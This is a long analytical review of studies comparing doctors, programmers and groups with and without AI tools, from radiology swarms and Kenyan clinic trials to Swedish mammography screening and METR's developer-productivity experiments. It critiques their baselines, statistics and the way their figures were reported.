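The swarm again made a third fewer errors than individuals, but half of that gain remains when the same doctors vote or average their answers instead. Going from one radiologist to a vote of six or seven added about 4 points, and replacing the vote with the software added another 4. A study that reports only the individual and swarm scores, as the 2018 study did, wrongly attributes the group-size gain to the software, along with the rest of the 8 points.

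Even the second 4 points may not come entirely from the software. The radiologists had already assessed each film before the swarm began, so the swarm also gave them a second look. To isolate the software's effect, researchers could ask the radiologists to reconsider each film alone and then take a vote of their second answers.

The half-and-half split is only approximate. In the group of seven, the average radiologist scored 75%, the vote 78%, the averaged probability 80% and the swarm 84%, so pooling accounts for between a third and just over half of the gain. In the group of six, it accounts for a third. Pooling accounts for more of the gain on other measures. AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen film with pneumonia gets a higher probability than one without, was 0.785 for individuals, 0.853 for the average of their probabilities and 0.868 for the swarm, so averaging achieved about four-fifths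 of the gain. For the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, the share is 87%.

The swarm lowered mean absolute error from 0.266 to 0.233, while averaging lowered it only to 0.264. But this measure cannot show a benefit from averaging. The truth is always 0 or 1 and every estimate lies between them, so the error of the average is exactly the average of the errors. A group can reduce it only by giving more confident answers on the films it judges correctly, not by cancelling out its members' mistakes.

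Patel and colleagues report that the swarm was significantly more accurate than the vote (p < 0.05), but the difference was significant only when they combined the two groups. They treated the combined results as 100 cases, although both groups had read the same 50 films. The interval around each swarm's accuracy runs from 74% to 94%. The combined interval runs from 78% to 90%, which is about as narrow as it would be if the second group had read 50 new films. It therefore overstates how precisely the study estimates the swarms' accuracy on X-rays in general.

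The comparison with AI also changed a lot in a year. CheXMax was right on one film fewer than the swarm, and the difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.423). Its AUC was significantly higher (0.938 versus 0.868). The swarm had better Brier scores and absolute errors, but these measures take probabilities literally, which put CheXMax at a disadvantage because it rarely gave high probabilities and counted anything above about 4% as pneumonia. A hospital choosing between the two in 2019 would have had little reason to assemble six radiologists for every film.

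### Combining the swarm with the model

The best result in the 2019 paper came from a fixed combination rule. CheXMax diagnosed every film first. If its probability was between 2.5% and 5.5%, close to its cut-off, the swarm's diagnosis replaced the model's, as happened for 20 of the 50 films. Patel and colleagues give the combined accuracy as 92% in the text and 91% in a table, and their counts support 91%. That is 7 points higher than the swarm, which was more accurate than the model, so the result counts as complementarity even though the doctors never saw the model's output.

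The improvement comes from very few patients. Two groups read each of the 20 films, and they overruled CheXMax in 11 of their 40 diagnoses. They were right in 10 of those 11. Together with the other published counts, this implies that both groups correctly cleared the same five healthy patients whom CheXMax had weakly flagged, and that one group missed a case of pneumonia.

Patel and colleagues chose the band using the same films they scored it on. They also decided to combine the model and the swarm after noticing that, on those films, the model was better at finding pneumonia and the swarm was better at ruling it out. A rule designed this way tends to perform better on those films than it would on new patients.

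The researchers checked whether the result depended on the exact band of films passed to the swarm. They started with the films nearest the cut-off, took equal numbers of positive and negative ones, and varied how many they passed on. Accuracy rose from 82% with no films passed to 90% with 14% passed, then stayed between 88% and 92% until they passed more than 32%. It fell back to 84% when the swarm diagnosed every film. This is good evidence that they didn't just find one lucky band, but it doesn't show that the rule would work elsewhere, because every version used the same 50 films, including the same five healthy patients.

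The paper also lacks a test of the same rule with a majority vote instead of the swarm. Across the whole set, the vote correctly cleared about 92% of healthy patients and the swarm 93%, so a plain vote might have corrected most of the same mistakes.

### The knee study at UCSF

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco tested the software independently of the company and, from the start, compared it with pooled votes. Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists*, asked three experienced radiologists and five trainees (residents) to look for damage to the meniscus, a cartilage in the knee, on 36 MRI scans. Participants read the scans alone and, at least 15 days later, as a swarm. The main reference for correct answers was what surgeons had found inside the knees.

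The researchers measured agreement with that reference using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Group | Majority vote | Most confident member | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 radiologists | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 3 residents | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
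| 5 residents | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

In the abstract of a preprint with the same title, Shah, Astuto and colleagues (2021) called the rise from 0.11 to 0.34 a 23% improvement and the rise from 0.07 to 0.37 a 30% improvement. These figures are differences in kappa multiplied by 100, not percentages of scans or relative gains, which would be 209% and 429%.

The radiologists' majority vote correctly identified 2 of the 15 healthy knees and all 21 damaged ones. Their swarm identified 8 of the healthy knees and 19 of the damaged ones. The swarm therefore made four more correct calls across the 36 knees, which raised accuracy on whether a knee was damaged from 64% to 75%.

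A majority vote of the five residents identified none of the healthy knees, while their swarm identified five. This is the strongest evidence that the software can do something a vote cannot. Pooling answers cancels errors that differ between people, but these residents shared a tendency to see damage in healthy knees. People who can see that others disagree might reconsider a mistake that a vote would confirm.

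But some of the change could also come from reading the scans a second time, since the votes came from the first reading and the swarm's answers from a later one. The gain also depended on the reference. When the researchers used the senior radiologist's opinion instead of the surgeons' findings, the five residents' kappa rose only from 0.32 to 0.39. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few scans to show a statistically significant difference between the swarm and individuals or majority votes.

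### How the figures spread

News coverage of the 2018 study repeated its percentages but often changed their meaning. IEEE Spectrum described the swarm as 33% more accurate than individual doctors, when the relative gain in accuracy was 12%. VentureBeat reported a 22% advantage over radiologists working alone, although that figure came from the comparison with CheXNet. In *Artificial swarm intelligence diagnoses pneumonia better than individual computer or doctor* (Liu, 2018), Unanimous AI's chief executive, Louis Rosenberg, gave 22% as the reduction in errors compared with CheXNet. The actual reduction was 55%, so the 22% figure understated his own result.

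Reports of the study also presented differences in kappa as percentage improvements. The UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging announced a "23% improvement in agreement with ground truth". Shah and colleagues wrote in the journal version that the swarm improved agreement by "up to 32%", although the largest difference from a majority vote in their table is 0.30. In a case study, Unanimous AI (2021) said the overall quality of the diagnoses was up to 32% better.

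In 2024, Unanimous AI researchers were still reporting that swarms of doctors had cut diagnostic errors by 33% compared with "traditional methods" (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*). That is true if the traditional method is one doctor reading alone, but their own 2019 data show a 20% reduction compared with a majority vote.

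### Do the company's later studies use pooled votes?

Unanimous AI's newer software replaces the puck with text chat. It divides a large group into rooms of about four to seven people and puts an AI agent in each. The agents pass arguments between rooms, and a language model estimates which answer each person supports and how strongly. The company's researchers have tried the software on an IQ test, fantasy football and sports forecasts. Only some of these studies include a pooled vote.

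| Task | Individuals | Pooled vote | Group with software | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-test questions (2024) | 45.7% | 64.1% | 80.5% | None |
| Fantasy football points (2024) | 77.2 | 74.2 | 86.8 | None |
| Baseball winners (2025) | Not reported | Not reported | 58% | Betting odds, 55% |
| Basketball against the spread (2026) | 52% | Not reported | 62% | Prediction market, 55% |
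| Baseball winners, with a search agent (2026) | Not reported | Not reported | 76% | Same-sized groups without the agent, 60% |

The IQ study, *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), repeats the pattern from radiology. Pooling accounts for 18 of the 35 points gained, or 53%, yet the abstract mentions only the comparison with individuals. The pooled baseline was also weaker than it could have been, because the researchers simulated votes within small subgroups and then took a vote of the subgroups' answers. This usually loses information compared with counting everyone's vote directly.

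Pooled votes are sometimes a weak baseline. In the fantasy football study, groups of fans had to choose five players within a budget. Picking the most popular player for each position gave a worse team than the median fan's, perhaps because a good team depends on how the choices fit together. The median fan was the better baseline, and the group using the software scored almost 10 points more than the median fan.

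The first sports forecasting study left out both baselines. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in an Authentic Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), groups predicted the winners of 59 baseball games. The headline accuracy of 78% covers the 27 games on which the groups were most confident. They were right on 41% of the other 32 games and 58% of all 59. The betting odds implied 55% for the same picks.

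In a basketball study, *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) collected each person's prediction before the discussion, so they could have calculated a vote. They reported only the individuals' average accuracy, which was 52%. The groups were right on 31 of 50 games, or 62%, which was not quite significantly better than chance (p = 0.059). Excluding the 12 games with the least discussion raised accuracy to 68%, which the researchers compared with the prediction market Polymarket's 55% over all 50 games (p = 0.062). Unanimous AI's later announcement, *We've Been Busy*, described 62% against 55% as a statistically significant margin.

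The company's most recent study controls for group size much better. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, randomly gave half of their four- and five-person groups an AI agent that searched the internet and offered relevant facts. The other groups used the same chat platform without the agent. Groups with the agent picked the winner in 76% of baseball games, compared with 60% for groups without it (p = 0.050). When they predicted whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line, groups with the agent were right 41% of the time and groups without it 45%, a difference that was not significant.

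The groups were the same size, so pooling cannot explain the 16-point gain in picking winners. Better information might explain it, since the agent brought in facts from the internet. The researchers did not test a group whose members had time set aside to search for themselves, and they did not have the AI make its own forecasts.

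## Doctors assisted by AI in clinical trials

The swarm studies compared software with groups of eight and thirteen radiologists, and groups that small are common in medical AI research. In a 2020 BMJ review of studies comparing AI with clinicians, Nagendran and colleagues noted how few experts served as comparators. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of AI in cancer care, reports an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range from 1 to 109. Leaving out the study with 109 lowers the average to about 10. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, an April 2026 meta-analysis, counts only 13 clinicians in total across four studies of AI for spotting aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery.

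The studies included about three doctors each. If doctors' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of three has a standard error of 5.8 points, so an AI's 5-point lead over "clinicians" could reflect which three took part.

Studies like these also compare AI with doctors, whereas a hospital usually wants to know what happens when its doctors use AI. Randomised trials can show this. The most useful ones compare doctors who have AI with doctors who work as usual, using their normal reference tools or consulting colleagues.

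### GPT-4 alone, and doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to two groups of 25. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and one group could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Doctors listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

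The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

The researchers also had GPT-4 answer each case three times on its own. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI. This suggests that GPT-4 could produce much better answers than the doctors with access to it submitted. Without the AI-alone arm, the obvious conclusion would have been that GPT-4 could add little to what doctors already knew or could find with Google. Augmentation was 2 points, and complementarity, based on the medians, was about −16 points.

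The gap is very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30 points, partly because the analysis uses six cases and treats GPT-4 as a single participant. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Doctors earned points for explaining evidence and next steps, which they had to type within the hour, while GPT-4 can write a full answer in seconds.

A more basic objection is that GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that researchers wrote and refined over several rounds. The doctors got no training in prompting, and 9 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a language model at most once. A doctor who copied GPT-4's replies to their own questions might have scored much lower than 92%, so in this trial the AI-alone baseline may be well above the always-defer baseline. Goh and colleagues saved chat transcripts for 22 of the 25 doctors. Grading GPT-4's replies in those transcripts could have shown how many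 points the doctors lost through poor prompts and how many by rejecting good advice.

The cases were also tidy summaries, written after clinicians had questioned and examined the patients and decided which facts mattered, so even the "AI alone" score depended on human work. Goh and colleagues say the result does not justify letting a language model diagnose patients without a doctor's oversight. The use of prepared summaries weakens any claim about replacing doctors, but it matters less for the comparison between the three arms, because all three used the same summaries.

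### Better prompts and longer consultations

Everett and colleagues addressed the prompting problem in a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*. The gap in Goh's trial had led them to build a custom version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with doctors on a diagnosis. They tested it as a source of first opinions and of second opinions. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, both arrangements beat conventional resources, but neither was shown to be better than the AI alone. This suggests that better-designed access can produce augmentation without complementarity.

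Goh's group also ran a larger trial on treatment decisions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, with 92 doctors and five cases. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). However, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, an October 2026 review, reports that doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. A group required to spend two extra minutes per case without AI would have shown how much of the gain came from the added time. *AI Consilium* notes that in this trial too, doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

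In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, doctors with a model's advice outperformed doctors without it, but the gain depended heavily on the format of the advice. The gains were not statistically significant for the model's standard answer (5.0 points, −1.8 to 11.8) or for a list of possible diagnoses (2.5 points, −4.0 to 9.0). *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The effects varied a lot, and there was a substantial risk of publication bias.

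Small trials are likely to exaggerate effects even when researchers plan them carefully. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports needing 35 doctors per group to detect a 16-point difference, assuming a standard deviation of 24 points. With those numbers, only a difference of about 11 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true gain were 6.5 points, as in the treatment trial, every significant gain would overstate it by at least 70%. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used a more precise design, in which each of 101 attending physicians worked both with and without AI.

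### Errors per 100 visits in Nairobi

Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) worked with OpenAI to study real visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes as they typed. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

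Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Each patient's group depended on which clinician saw them, and patients were not randomised. The study covered almost 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians, but the error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, judged the notes from those visits without knowing who had used AI. OpenAI selected the panel, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

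The abstract reports relative reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors. The paper also gives the number of visits needed to avoid one error, 18.1 for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment, so readers can calculate the approximate error rates.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction | Errors avoided per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 8.8 |
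| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 7.2 |

The relative reduction was larger for diagnosis than for treatment, but the tool prevented more treatment errors because they were more common without it. The abstract's figures "in absolute terms" are 22,000 visits a year spared a diagnostic error and 29,000 spared a treatment error. These are projections for Penda's 400,000 annual visits, so they depend on the size of the network. Neither the projections nor the percentages show that about half of the visits with AI still had a treatment error. The panel defined treatment errors broadly, though, and included prescribing a stronger antibiotic than necessary.

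The comparison has strengths. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors barely changed when the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics. Pairs of physicians rating the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

More seriously, the panel saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long for clinicians with AI and 490 for the others, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. This could help explain why history-taking improved most, but it explains the fall in inappropriate prescriptions less convincingly.

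The clinicians with AI also had the advantage of longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for the others. Korom and colleagues found fewer treatment errors with AI even among visits of the same length, but clinicians decided how long to spend, so that comparison is not randomised.

The other advantage for clinicians with AI was coaching. In the first month, many of them did not act on red alerts, so Penda appointed peer champions, coached people individually and told clinicians with AI how they ranked against their colleagues. The reported reductions come from the period after this effort began. In the month before, diagnostic errors were 6% lower with AI and treatment errors 4% lower, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Penda was still fixing delays in the software during that month, so coaching may not account for the whole change. But the main result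 compares clinicians who had both AI and coaching with clinicians who had neither. That is the right comparison for a clinic network deciding whether to adopt both. To measure what the AI adds, the other clinicians would need similar coaching about common mistakes.

### Did the patients get better?

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients seen by doctors assisted by AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not significant, and only about 40% of patients answered.

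*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger test of outcomes in the same network. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged these events without knowing which clinicians had AI.

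Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably reversed because the two groups were spread unevenly. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result is good evidence of a difference. The raw figures amount to between one and two extra failures per 1,000 patients with AI, and the adjusted estimate to five fewer, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more.

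Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. If AI cut failures by 16%, as it did diagnostic errors in the earlier study, it would prevent about 3 failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the interval. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result. Clinicians with AI again got better ratings for their notes, and their treatment plans had 71% higher odds of being rated appropriate. The two studies give good evidence that the tool improves what clinicians write down and reasonable evidence that it improves their decisions, but they don't show that it makes patients healthier.

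In the second trial, the physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most urgent advice, and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought 72% of these choices were unjustified. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians had no extra incentive to use the tool, so the tool's benefits in this trial may be smaller than a well-managed rollout could achieve.

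### Breast screening against two radiologists

Two radiologists normally read every scan in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) tested AI against that standard in the MASAI trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The baseline was therefore the combined judgment of more than one doctor, which the first swarm study lacked.

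A computer randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two groups after their scans. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or more. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or lower, and two read each scan that scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Two radiologists | Difference |
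|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | +1.4 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 14.6 | 14.5 | +0.1 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 | −0.21 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 1,155 | 2,075 | −920 |

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (confidence interval 9% to 51%), an increase of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, or one more for about every 700 screened. The relative increase is nearly twice the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors in Nairobi, but the absolute difference is about a fortieth as large (0.14 per 100 women against 5.5 per 100 visits). Neither comparison shows which result matters more, because a missed cancer is far worse than most of the errors the Nairobi panel counted.

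The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so the same 16 people worked in both groups. This prevents differences in skill from favouring either group, but it does not show how much the gain would vary with other radiologists. The published intervals reflect only variation between women. The radiologists also knew which scans came with AI, although biopsies and surgical samples confirmed the cancers.

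Finding more cancers at screening is useful if it prevents harm later, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% fell just within that margin. This strongly supports cutting radiologists' reading by 44%, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The medical news site ecancer still announced that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

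Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. A July 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls this a 6.7% increase, shortly after giving the 29% increase in detection. The 6.7 is a difference in percentage points, while the 29% is a relative increase. The relative increase in sensitivity was 9%.

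The rise in sensitivity is also less direct evidence of benefit than it seems. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, more than two-thirds of the improvement. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and finding those early could help. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. That favours the first explanation, but only longer follow-up can show whether it is right.

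MASAI had no AI-alone group. In another Swedish study, Dembrower and colleagues found that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists, according to the trade news site AuntMinnie. If that also held for MASAI's software and patients, some of the improvement over double reading might not require a radiologist to read every scan. Hernström and colleagues had a risk score for almost every woman in the AI group, and later diagnoses now show which low-scoring women had cancer. They could use these records to estimate how many of the cancers the software would have flagged alone, and how many false alarms it would have raised.

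## Software developers with coding assistants

Researchers scored the doctors in those trials mainly on the quality of their decisions. With programmers, they more often measure how long a task takes with and without a coding assistant. Two such experiments reached opposite results. Freelancers with an assistant finished in less than half the time, while experienced developers took about a fifth longer when they could use AI. Both results were statistically significant, and both samples were small.

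### One task and 95 freelancers

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code and whole functions as a programmer types. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers through Upwork and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript and could search the internet as usual. The researchers measured how long each person took to pass 12 automatic tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

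Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Halving the time doubles the speed, so people with Copilot worked about 2.3 times as fast, not "55.8% faster" as the paper puts it. The confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 9 times as fast. The experiment is good evidence that Copilot helped on this task, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

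The wide confidence interval in the Copilot study by Peng and colleagues reflects only differences between freelancers, because everyone did the same task. That task probably suited the AI, since simple web servers are common in the public code that models learn from. The researchers acknowledged that results might differ on other tasks and that they had not studied code quality. Three of the four worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The study's finding that less experienced programmers gained more, which later reviews often repeat, had a p-value of 0.06.

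Larger or more realistic trials found smaller gains. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google engineers in which AI cut the time needed for a set task by about 21%, again with a wide interval. Cui and colleagues ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, according to the summary in *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives separate estimates of 13% to 22% for Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% for Accenture, and notes that Cui and colleagues warned of imprecise estimates and low compliance.

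The 26% gain in output that Cui and colleagues found is closer to a fifth of the original Copilot effect than to roughly half, as *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes it. The review compares the gain in output directly with the original study's 55.8% cut in time, but a cut of that size lets a programmer do 126% more work per hour. The estimate of a fifth is rough because Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks without measuring the hours spent on them.

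### Sixteen developers and 246 of their own tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a more realistic test in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

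Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

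The researchers fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip, so AI use could not change the number of tasks. Many other studies count lines of code or pull requests, which are sets of changes a developer submits to a project. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or splitting the same work into more pieces.

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts for forecasts. The economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

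Neither Peng's experiment nor METR's had an AI-alone group. Becker and colleagues reported early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution on some of the same projects. The agents usually left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a person would have had to finish the work.

### What randomising tasks can and cannot do

If METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, the faster programmers might have ended up in one group by chance. If average task times vary between developers with a standard deviation of 30%, chance differences between two groups of eight would give the result a standard error of 15 percentage points, before counting any variation between tasks. With an error that large, METR could not have distinguished a 19% slowdown from luck.

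METR had each of its 16 developers work both with and without AI, so a fast programmer shortened the average time in both conditions. It randomised 246 tasks rather than the developers, which gave it far more units to compare.

The developers' forecasts improved precision further. Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the tasks:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

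Change in time = e^β − 1

AI is 1 if the developer could use it on that task and 0 otherwise. Including the forecast corrects for chance differences in difficulty. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but the tasks with AI allowed had looked slightly harder in advance, and accounting for this lowered the estimate to 19%. The forecasts also captured most of the differences in speed between developers, so including them controlled for some of the same variation as the within-person design.

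We can't learn much from either technique about developers outside the study. METR recruited participants through its own contacts and by approaching active contributors, so they were not a random sample of even this small population. When Becker and colleagues calculated uncertainty by resampling developers as well as tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The original interval starts at 2%, so a slightly wider one could include zero. The estimate is also only about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so if the true slowdown is small, 19% probably exaggerates it.

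The study is much stronger evidence against the predicted speed-up than for a slowdown. On the scale of the equation, the developers' forecast of a 24% cut in time is more than five standard errors from the result. The forecast would still be inconsistent with the data if the true standard error were twice as large. A sample of sixteen developers was therefore enough to show that AI was not giving people like them the gains they expected, but too small to establish that it slows them down.

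### Why self-reports are a weak basis for a claim

The developers in METR's experiment estimated afterward that AI had cut their time by 20%. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who believes AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. People who do a task with AI don't observe how long it would have taken without AI, so they have to imagine that baseline, and these developers set it about 50% too high.

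The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged the effect of the tool, possibly because work felt easier with AI, as some of them reported. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued it but isn't evidence that it saved them time.

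By contrast, Peng's freelancers who had used Copilot estimated an average gain of 35%, well below the measured one. The group without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave the same average estimate of what they would have gained. Using the tool for about an hour had apparently taught people little about how much time it saved. Because self-reports were too high in one experiment and too low in the other, researchers cannot correct them with a standard discount.

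Self-reports are still the most common evidence about developers' productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). METR (2026) also used them in early 2026, when it asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI. It asked about value because questions about speed can mislead when AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but the gain in value is small if the chart is only a minor convenience. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, but METR gave reasons to doubt gains that large.

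### Objections and METR's replies

One objection to METR's 2025 result is that its developers had little to gain from AI because they already knew their projects so well. Becker and colleagues largely agree, and they leave open the possibility of large speed-ups on new projects or in code the developer doesn't know. In their study, the slowdown was greater on tasks that developers had more experience with, and several developers said AI was most useful on unfamiliar ones.

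Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models, so another objection is that they had not learned to use the tool. But METR gave them basic training, and found a similar slowdown among those with and without Cursor experience. Leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The study had too few heavy Cursor users to show whether long practice helps. The only developer who had reported more than 50 hours on Cursor seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks reduced the group's estimated speed-up to about zero.

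METR also checked for problems with the data. Measuring time from screen recordings gave a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from self-reported time on the same tasks. Among developers who completed every assigned task, the slowdown was 21%. Developers wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time when they had AI, so they may have done more work per task, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.16). METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five and against six, with the other ten unclear. It warned that it had too little data to test so many subgroups reliably.

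The developers had mostly used leading models of the time. Becker and colleagues did not rebut the objection that these would soon be out of date, and did not need to. They wrote that better models might well speed up the same people on the same projects, which would take a new experiment to test.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began the new experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, the researchers reported that they no longer trusted the design. The results covered more than 800 tasks:

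| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither new estimate is distinguishable from zero. If the estimates in the first two rows were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, which is some evidence that the effect of AI had changed. But only 10 of the 16 original developers returned, and the conditions were different.

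The main difficulty was the no-AI condition. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

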